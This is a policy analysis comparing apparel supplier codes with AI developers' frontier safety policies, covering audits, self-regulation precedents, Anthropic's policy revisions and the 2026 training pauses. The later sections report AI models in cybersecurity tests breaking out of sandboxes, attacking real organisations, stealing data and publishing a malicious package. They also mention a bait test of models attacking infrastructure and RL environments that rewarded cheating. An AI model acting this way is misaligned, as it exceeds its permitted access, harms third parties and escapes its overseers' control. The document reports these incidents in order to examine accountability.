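# Differences between apparel supplier codes and AI developers' own safety policies

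## How supplier codes and AI safety policies work

A supplier code is a clothing brand's written set of labour and safety standards for the factories that make its goods, which the brand usually does not own. Brands began writing these codes in the early 1990s in response to campaigns against sweatshops. An AI safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and guarding against severe harm, such as someone using a model to build a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two examples.

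Apparel companies and AI developers both wrote their own standards under public pressure, when legislators had written few, and asked the public to trust them. Supplier codes have a record of about thirty years, much of it disappointing, which suggests that AI developers' promises may disappoint too. Whether that comparison holds depends on how the codes and policies work, starting with who makes the promises and who checks them.

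### A supplier code from drafting to dismissal

Nike is a useful example because it publishes its rules for nearly every step. Its Code of Conduct contains the basic requirements, and a much longer manual, the Code Leadership Standards, explains how factories should meet them. In the July edition of the manual, Nike (2025) set out 52 standards, on matters including machine guards, drinking water, working hours and the right to join a union. Workers must be at least 16. Where local law and Nike's standard differ, the factory has to follow whichever protects workers more. Vandenbroucke points out in *The Evolution of Codes of Conduct to Ensure Labor Rights* that the buyer sets the standards alone and monitors compliance, while the supplier carries the main responsibility for meeting them and often the cost as well.

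The code then goes into the contract. An earlier Nike code came with a Memorandum of Understanding that business partners had to sign, certifying that they obeyed local rules on wages, overtime and child labour. Today compliance is "a condition of doing business" with the company. Managers must write an internal code that contains at least everything in Nike's, post it in languages that the workers understand, and train new staff in it. They may not subcontract Nike's work without written approval. A new supplier of finished goods must also earn at least a Bronze rating before it starts full production, according to Nike's web page *Responsible Supply Chain*.

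After the contract, a factory undergoes a social audit, which is an inspection against a supplier code, usually by a private firm that the brand or the factory pays. Nike now accepts assessments that several brands share, partly to spare factories repeated, nearly identical visits. The factory first assesses itself. An approved verifier then tours the site, reads the records, talks to managers and interviews a sample of workers in confidence. Inspectors may arrive without notice, and the factory must let them in at once. The manual also bars managers from coaching workers on their answers, keeping a second set of books on wages and hours, or giving an auditor a gift of any value, which suggests that these things have happened in the past. According to Nike's *Human Rights and Labor Compliance Standards*, the company also relies on audits by the Fair Labor Association and on assessments by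 Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization. Scholars disagree about how far to trust such inspections.

If an inspector finds a violation, Nike first helps the factory fix it. A factory that makes no good-faith effort may lose some of its orders or, eventually, all of them. Nike reduces orders over a set period so that workers do not lose everything at once, and in risky cases it forms a working group to oversee the exit. Nike reports that 90 per cent of the facilities in its extended supply chain met its foundational standards at the end of the 2025 financial year. This figure measures compliance with the standards. Most of the academic research addresses the harder question of whether the standards make workers better off.

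### What the sweatshop record shows

Vandenbroucke (2023), in *The portrayal of effectiveness of supplier codes of conduct*, reviewed 1,953 papers and kept the 33 that tested empirically whether codes change labour conditions. Ten found no improvement or only a marginal one, five judged codes effective with reservations, and eight found gains specifically in occupational health and safety. None of the studies that reported separately on freedom of association found that a code had strengthened it. Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling*, likewise describe growing evidence that this kind of private regulation has not brought lasting improvement. Harvard Business School's summary for managers, *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, reports that in the Chinese factories they examined, better compliance on wages, hours, overtime pay and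 social security was not associated with a buyer's audit scores, its share of the factory's output or the length of the relationship. LeBaron (2026), in *Twenty-Five More Years of CSR?*, treats the failure of voluntary schemes against forced labour as well known, and cites studies that found forced labour in supply chains covered by several schemes at once. The "sweatshop record" covers more than clothing, since LeBaron discusses forced labour in every industry and Vandenbroucke's 33 studies include toys, electronics and Peruvian vegetables. The record is also more mixed than its reputation suggests. Codes seem to have made some factories physically safer, but to have brought little reliable improvement in pay and hours and almost none in workers' ability to organise.

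### An AI safety policy from threshold to publication

A supplier code sets rules for a separate factory, whereas an AI developer writes its own safety policy, builds the model the policy covers, and decides whether the model has passed. By 2025 twelve companies had published such policies. Much of the impetus came from a 2024 summit in Seoul, where the major American developers promised world leaders to maintain and follow safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews all twelve policies for SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. The policies vary in rigour, but as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out, they all define tiers of risk and attach particular safeguards to each.

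The first element is the capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at a model able to guide someone with basic scientific training through the production of a dangerous pathogen. Nobody can test that directly without committing a crime, so the developer needs a stand-in, such as the model's score on a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. Stelling and colleagues call such a measurable stand-in a key risk indicator. They pair it with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work and here might be the share of dangerous requests that the developer's filters block. Together the indicators form a conditional promise that if the troubleshooting score reaches a level *r*, the blocking rate must reach a level *k*.

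Choosing *r* and *k* is the hardest part. According to SaferAI, a developer should first state the probability and severity of harm it is prepared to accept, then show by modelling that a blocking rate of *k* keeps the risk below that level. It should set *r* cautiously, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

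Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer must have the safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues divide them into three groups. Containment measures are information security measures meant to stop a thief from stealing the model, or the model from copying itself out of the company's systems. Deployment measures, such as filtering questions and answers or monitoring accounts, are meant to prevent misuse by customers. Assurance processes provide positive evidence that the model is safe where containment and deployment measures fall short.

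Someone then decides whether to release the model. Ideally, the decision is nearly automatic, because a developer that cannot reach *k* has committed in advance to pausing development or deployment. The published policies are looser. Most companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who has the final word or a veto. Models can also pose a danger without a public release, because developers use them inside the company (internal deployment). California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, also covers this use.

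An AI developer publishes its safety policy, which it is free to rewrite, as Anthropic has done. When it releases a new model, it normally also publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied. Readers can compare the two documents to judge whether the company followed its policy.

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would still score only 54. The standard is arguably strict, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods and AI developers only a few years. The grades also cover only the written policies, and a company might do more or less than it has written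 down. The SaferAI team concludes that the policies work better as tools for a company's internal use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

### Who has compared the two

Direct comparisons of supplier codes with AI safety policies are scarce. The closest is a few paragraphs in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto and OpenAI. They cite the supply contracts of Nike, Apple and Walmart as examples of private regulation. The buyer writes standards on child labour or workplace safety into a contract, may pay a monitor to check compliance, and punishes a breach with a fine or by ending the contract.

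After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, American companies such as Gap set up an Alliance, whose members put common safety standards into their supply contracts and ran a shared inspection service. European companies such as H&M went further and set up an Accord, which had union representatives on its governing board and arbitrators who could enforce both the safety standards and the commitments to fund safety work.

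Clark and Hadfield proposed a market of private regulators, which governments would oversee and AI companies would have to hire. They used retailers' contracts to help show that private bodies already do a good deal of regulating, not to warn about sweatshops. They criticise self-regulation for lacking political accountability and do not base that criticism on the labour record. They could not have compared supplier codes with AI safety policies, because developers had not yet published policies like today's.

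Other work applies the rules for physical supply chains to the firms and workers who supply AI companies. Widder and Wong (2023) note that the United States bars goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove they were made without Uyghur forced labour, and they see an opening for similar protection of the low-paid workers who label data for AI systems. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that AI companies are not currently meeting their obligations under supply chain due diligence laws, which require companies to look for abuses among their suppliers and act on them. In this work the AI developer is the buyer, as Nike is in apparel. The developer's promises about its own models are a separate subject.

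Writers on the self-regulation of AI developers have tended to use models other than apparel supplier codes. Stelling and colleagues draw on high-risk engineering. An article in Lawfare recommends that developers protect their internal safety overseers as American law protects the heads of independent agencies, for example against removal. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* is closer to the present subject. It argues that private governance can work for most technologies but that AI is an exception, though it discusses a Californian bill on private AI governance rather than labour codes. None of these sources sets out the four differences below, which are inferences from how the two instruments work and need testing.

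### When a difference matters

Any two things differ in countless ways, so a list of differences does not by itself defeat an analogy. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a way to sort these differences in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). One of her examples compares gas molecules with billiard balls. Shared properties, such as moving and colliding, make up what she called the positive analogy. Differences, such as the fact that only the balls have colours, make up the negative analogy. Hesse judged whether a difference matters by the causal connections among the properties of the more familiar thing, in this case the billiard balls. Colour does not affect how the balls rebound, so its absence from molecules does not weaken the theory of gases. The theory would fail if molecules did not collide.

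A difference between supplier codes and AI safety policies matters only if it affects the mechanism that produced the gap between written promises and practice, which organisation theorists call decoupling. Vandenbroucke separates two forms of it. In the first, a company adopts a code and changes nothing. In the second, it sets up audits in earnest, but they do not improve conditions because the factory's managers have an interest in a good rating and put their effort into getting one. Some suppliers learn what the buyer expects to see and otherwise carry on as before. Kuruvilla and colleagues add opacity to the explanation. When it is hard to see how practices relate to results, the two can diverge.

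What a company makes is nearly irrelevant to this comparison, even though the most conspicuous difference is that Nike's suppliers make shoes and shirts while AI developers make software. The incentive to polish a rating does not depend on the product, and researchers have found weak or uneven results in toy factories and vegetable farms as well as in garment factories. A few of the studies in Vandenbroucke's review list product complexity among the factors that affect compliance. The product can therefore matter slightly, but only by changing something else, such as how closely buyer and supplier work together.

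Better Work's *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* (2025) draws on 5,330 of the programme's own factory assessments, made in seven countries between 2015 and 2020. Public disclosure improved compliance with the standards whose results were published and, to some extent, with standards whose results were not. If publicity changes what factories do, then differences in what outsiders can see of garment factories and AI developers matter when using the sweatshop record as a guide to AI safety policies. Those differences may make the record either too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough.

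Four differences have a plausible claim to pass the test:

- A brand writes its code for other firms, whereas an AI developer writes its safety policy for itself.
- Outsiders can sometimes get into a factory or meet its workers at the gate, but they rarely see an AI developer break its policy, because the tests and the decisions take place inside the company.
- A locked fire exit or an unpaid hour of overtime wrongs someone today, while most of the harm that AI safety policies address has not happened and may never happen.
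- Garment workers suffer the violations themselves and can describe them. When a developer skips a safety test there is no injured workforce to report it, and the people at risk may be members of the public who have never heard of the test.

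## Binding a supplier and binding oneself

An apparel brand that publishes a supplier code promises that other companies will behave well, and leaves most of the work to them. An AI developer that publishes a safety policy has to do the work itself, and it loses sales if the policy calls for a delay.

### A promise for another firm to keep

From the 1980s, as governments loosened limits on trade and investment, retailers and brands increasingly bought goods from suppliers instead of making them. LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017), in *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime*, argue that this let companies raise profits while moving risk, legal liability and employers' duties onto their suppliers. From interviews about consumer goods made in China, LeBaron and colleagues conclude that brands use audits mainly to protect their commercial interests. Weak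 results alone would not prove that motive, since a sincere brand could also fail.

In a supplier code, the brand promises to monitor the factory, and the factory promises to comply. The brand can fully keep its promise by paying for every inspection it announced, even if nothing changes for the workers. Shawn MacDonald, chief executive of the supply-chain research group Verité, makes this complaint in The Nation's *Why ‘Corporate Responsibility’ Campaigns Fail*. He says companies can count their audits and training sessions, but he wants to know what those lead to.

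Distance also gives the brand an excuse. Nike forbids subcontracting without written approval, but a factory with a tight deadline can still send part of an order to a workshop that the brand has never heard of and no inspector knows to visit. If a reporter later finds children working there, the brand can truthfully say that it did not know. The Nation reported that H&M's goods came from more than 800 suppliers with some 1.6 million workers, not counting the cotton supply. The Fair Labor Association found subcontracted child labour in Turkish cotton fields, and reported that companies looking for abuses often could not trace their supply chains to the end. Some of this ignorance is real, since nobody at a head office can watch 800 suppliers, but some is probably convenient, because a brand that looked harder would find problems it then had to pay to fix.

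### One firm as author and judge

An AI developer writes, interprets and applies its own rule, so it has far more control than a brand has over a supplier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff found transcripts in July 2026 suggesting that a model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the company stopped all such tests the same day. To stop work at a supplier's factory, Nike would have to act through the supplier, which is a separate company.

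The drawback is that the developer judges its own compliance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach that level. On 1 September the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) both that Astra had reached it and that the new safeguards were good enough for release.

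OpenAI did publish evidence. In a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, which baited models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But Astra still failed to refuse about one forbidden request in twelve in the first test, and OpenAI alone decided that the remaining layers of defence made up for this. OpenAI also decided against its own interests when it rated Astra Critical, since the rating obliged it to add safeguards and hold back some of the model's abilities.

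Anthropic's statements that summer show how hard it is for outsiders to follow such judgements. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. Few readers of the first statement would have expected this, though the two statements may be compatible because the pauses differed in scope.

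### What a promise costs to keep

A simple condition helps to compare the two structures. Suppose a company cares only about money. Let *c* be the cost of keeping a promise, *q* the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and *L* what the company would then lose in customers, fines and market value. Breaking the promise costs *qL* on average, so the company keeps it when

*c* < *qL*.

Dividing both sides by *q* shows that the loss has to exceed *c*/*q*.

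The following figures are invented. An AI developer's policy calls for an eight-week delay to a release, and each week costs $200 million, so the cost of keeping the promise, *c*, is $1.6 billion. If outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering that the developer skipped the delay, the loss from discovery must exceed $16 billion before keeping the promise pays. A clothing brand has promised to spend $5 million on monitoring its factories. Campaigners can ask how many inspections it paid for, so the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, and the loss must exceed only $10 million. The developer's figure is 1,600 times as large because its promise costs 320 times as much to keep and a breach is a fifth as likely to be discovered.

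Anthropic's market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so a fall of little more than 1 per cent in its share price would amount to a loss of $16 billion. The chance of exposure matters more. If it drops from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the loss has to exceed $160 billion.

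Suppose, again with invented numbers, that paying overtime properly costs the factory $300,000 a year, that an inspector has a 20 per cent chance of catching the underpayment, and that the brand would respond by withdrawing orders worth $1 million in profit. The expected loss from underpaying is $200,000, so the factory underpays. Meanwhile the brand spends its $5 million and keeps its own promise. This is one way an honest monitoring programme can produce little change. An AI developer cannot leave the expensive part of its promise to a supplier, so it has more to gain by breaking the promise.

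The condition leaves out several factors that may be important, and the first is conviction. Executives who believe that a model could help someone kill thousands of people have a reason to delay it even if nobody would ever find out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the company would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but this claim is hard to test.

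Employees can also influence a company's decisions by refusing to do the work, resigning or telling outsiders. Many of Anthropic's staff and some of its senior leaders signed a letter in the summer of 2026 calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. At OpenAI, researchers voiced safety concerns about a model called GPT-6.1 Astra before the company halted its rollout in September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

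Competition has the opposite effect. If a rival releases its own model during the eight-week delay and keeps the customers it wins, the delay costs more than eight weeks of sales. Worry about rivals was also a factor in Anthropic's decision earlier in 2026 to drop its pledge to pause unilaterally. Each developer loses less if all of them slow down together, which helps explain why Amodei wants a law that binds them all.

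Finally, the condition treats every breach as deliberate, but a company can break a promise without knowing it. In a follow-up to the July incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of how badly its models could misbehave. A larger penalty would not by itself have revealed what those checks had missed.

### Codes that bind their own signatories

Apparel offers little evidence on how companies behave when they write rules for themselves, but the chemical industry offers more. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt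 it. Nash observes that trade associations have written environmental codes only in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy, undisciplined or inherently unsafe.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for pollution. Members chose their own goals, assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

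King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction. This let them compare a large solvent plant with other large solvent plants instead of with a small paint factory.

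Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis more slowly. The gap was small, about 6 per cent of a standard deviation a year, and it stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That stricter test drew on less information, because only firms that joined late or left early could affect the result. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but the pace picked up after 1990 mainly among firms outside the programme.

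The study's statistical models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast firms improved. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. They may also have made progress on matters that the emissions data do not cover, such as accident prevention. Still, King and Lenox found no sign of an effect in ten years of data, and a programme that worked as claimed should have produced one.

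They suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". After an accident, a company could point to Responsible Care as proof that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders could no longer tell careful firms from careless ones. In the condition above, joining may have reduced *L* without raising *q* much. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company has a reason to let the others do the work.

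In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report that credited the research with helping the programme improve. Both the reply and the report suggest that the original version needed outside checks.

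Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to assess one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Drawing on his work, King and Lenox point to conditions that the chemical industry lacked. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a careful operator had less to fear from a careless rival. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

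In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager take encouragement from nuclear power and aviation, and recommend ways for AI industry groups to apply their lessons. AI resembles the nuclear industry in having few leading developers, but no regulator holds their rivalry in check as one did for the power companies. The developers' voluntary commitments also have little regulatory power behind them. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes a regulator that could block the release of a dangerous model, which suggests that he thinks the existing arrangements fall short. On the conditions that seem to have mattered most, AI safety policies look closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO.

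### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 and took significant losses as a result. These pauses are the best available test of whether developers will accept a loss to keep a safety promise, although most came after an embarrassing incident and only one clearly resulted from a written policy.

OpenAI's first pause came after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one by one. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning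 run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a second time on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that the models had to work with stored copies of web pages when training restarted.

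Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents. Its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, calls this pause similar to OpenAI's but apparently smaller.

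The slowdown of Astra is the clearest case of a policy at work. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required this. A written rule therefore delayed a valuable product before it had harmed anyone. But the announcement came less than three weeks after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face intrusion. In its August statement, OpenAI cited both the intrusion and Astra's possible Critical rating as background to the slowdown, and said it needed an approach that goes beyond the existing framework. It is hard to say how strictly OpenAI would have applied the rule if the intrusion had not happened.

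Two of Anthropic's decisions fit neither pattern. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because they had begun to reward cheating faster than staff could fix them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Nobody outside the company could have seen the faulty environments, so fear of exposure explains little about the freeze. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix them, because a model that learns to cheat on its tasks is a worse product.

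On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay quotes him as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research its successors. Smaller research continued, but UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others were following. It also reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay.

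This is the hardest of the pauses to explain with the condition *c* < *qL*. Amodei called the delays costly, and he announced them 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors were presumably watching closely. Conviction is the simplest explanation. Another is that Anthropic expected to gain something, such as influence over the law Amodei proposed in the same essay, or protection from an accident that would hurt a newly listed company badly. Both explanations could be true, and the delays don't show which mattered more.

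The pauses after the incidents are easier to explain. Once the public knew about the intrusions, another failure would have drawn immediate attention, so both *q* and *L* had probably risen. Some of the costs were also modest for companies of this size. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Its new monitoring is a larger and more lasting expense, adding roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the runs it covers. The research delays presumably cost even more, but OpenAI called that cost "great" and gave no figure.

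These examples also come from the companies themselves, which had good reason to announce a pause. A developer that carried on when its policy called for a pause would not have announced that.

### Developers have suppliers too

AI developers hire outside firms to test their models, which is an important exception to the contrast between a brand with factories and a developer on its own. In 2026, several developers learned that they did not know what was happening in a contractor's systems.

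The contractor was Irregular, a cybersecurity firm that builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. In a typical exercise, a model has to break into an imaginary company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. In fact they had access because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and neither firm noticed. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July, it found six in which models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

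In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model attacked the real company and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the last, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one before identifying the target as real and stopping. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

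OpenAI and Meta also reported break-ins during tests run by Irregular. The Next Web (2026) called Irregular a "single point of failure", and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* described the incidents as a supply chain problem. Both articles group the Hugging Face intrusion with the other incidents, but The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* treats it as a separate case, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment.

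This pattern is familiar from the clothing industry, where one company sets a standard, another does the work, and the first can honestly say it did not know about the breach. Meta blamed a configuration error by the testing firm. Anthropic acknowledged mistakes on both sides and undertook to fix the problems as if it alone were responsible. It then wrote a supplier code, asking every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to practices including a sealed environment, a check of the internet connection before each test and live monitoring.

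A developer's code for its testing firms should be easier to enforce than Nike's code for its suppliers. A developer has far fewer testing firms to watch than H&M has suppliers, and it can keep a record of what its models do. Anthropic began its review on a Thursday and had identified all three incidents by the next day, whereas no brand can go back and watch three months of work in a factory. But the records are useful only if somebody reads them, and before July Anthropic had generally reviewed just a sample of transcripts after the tests were over. A developer also sees only its own part of a contractor's business. When The Record asked Irregular whether the same fault had affected any other clients, the firm declined to say.

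## Changing the policy instead of breaking it

A company that writes its own rule can also rewrite it. The invented developer's policy calls for an eight-week delay that would cost $1.6 billion. If the developer skips the delay, it breaks its promise and has to worry that someone will find out. If its board deletes the requirement a week before the release, the model comes out on the same day with the same safeguards, and the public runs the same risk. But the developer has then kept to its policy, so there is no breach to discover or punish.

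### Supplier codes mostly failed in the factory

Studies of supplier codes describe a different failure. In both forms of decoupling that Vandenbroucke distinguishes, the code stays as strict as before and the factory falls short of it.

Nike may be an exception, because it appears to have weakened its age limit for shoe factories. In 1998 its chairman, Phil Knight, promised a minimum age of 18 in shoe factories and 16 in clothing factories, but the company's 2025 manual gives 16 as the minimum. A single age limit is weak evidence, though, and researchers mostly blame the codes' disappointing record on what happened in factories and audits, not on changes to the codes.

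Brands had little reason to soften their supplier codes, since a strict code that factories ignore costs brands almost nothing and still looks good in an annual report. An AI developer has more to gain from softening its own safety policy.

### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's revisions are unusually easy to follow because it keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online with a log of changes. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

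| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pledges not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Allows six months between full evaluations instead of three; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
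| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Stops requiring security against sophisticated insiders at the level known as ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removes the pause pledge; adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets outside trustees request external review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
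| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; limits who must receive fully unredacted Risk Reports |

Some of these changes tightened the policy, while others tightened it in one respect and loosened it in another. In version 3.0, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered models able to "significantly help" expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, a model had to be able to substitute for scarce human experts, which requires more capability, but the potential damage only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

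The largest change was to the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the 2023 original as a "public commitment" not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives recommendations for how the whole industry should keep risk low, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

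The old pledge had always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the institute GovAI writing in a personal capacity, describe how these became broader. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0 let Anthropic loosen them if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the American government to regulate.

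So the exit clause had grown from an emergency measure into a response to ordinary competition sixteen months before Anthropic removed the pledge. The wider clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not include it among the eleven notable changes in its changelog entry for version 2.0. In the same entry, the company said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

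### What replaced the pledge

For each capability threshold, Version 3.0 lists the measures Anthropic plans to take itself and a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do.

At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic's own plan commits to less than the industry recommendation. The recommendation asks a developer to argue convincingly that even thieves backed by a powerful state could not use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require a security standard known as RAND SL4. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious research into very strong security, without promising to achieve it. It also plans to keep logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results.

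Some firm commitments remain. Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The goals in its Roadmap are explicitly "not hard commitments", although the company says it will grade its progress publicly.

Appendix A of the policy adds commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold:

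- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The obligation ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if it has to.
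- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These commitments do not require Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation it gives as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence about its rivals is "clear" or "strong", and it concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell.

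Readers of version 3.0 could think that Anthropic had ruled out pausing on its own. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders cannot require Anthropic to pause just because it is free to. That freedom may still matter in practice. When Amodei postponed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model in November, the company probably could not have shown that its rivals were far behind, so Appendix A is unlikely to have required the delay.

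### The collective action argument

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development. The company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models or influence the rest of the industry.

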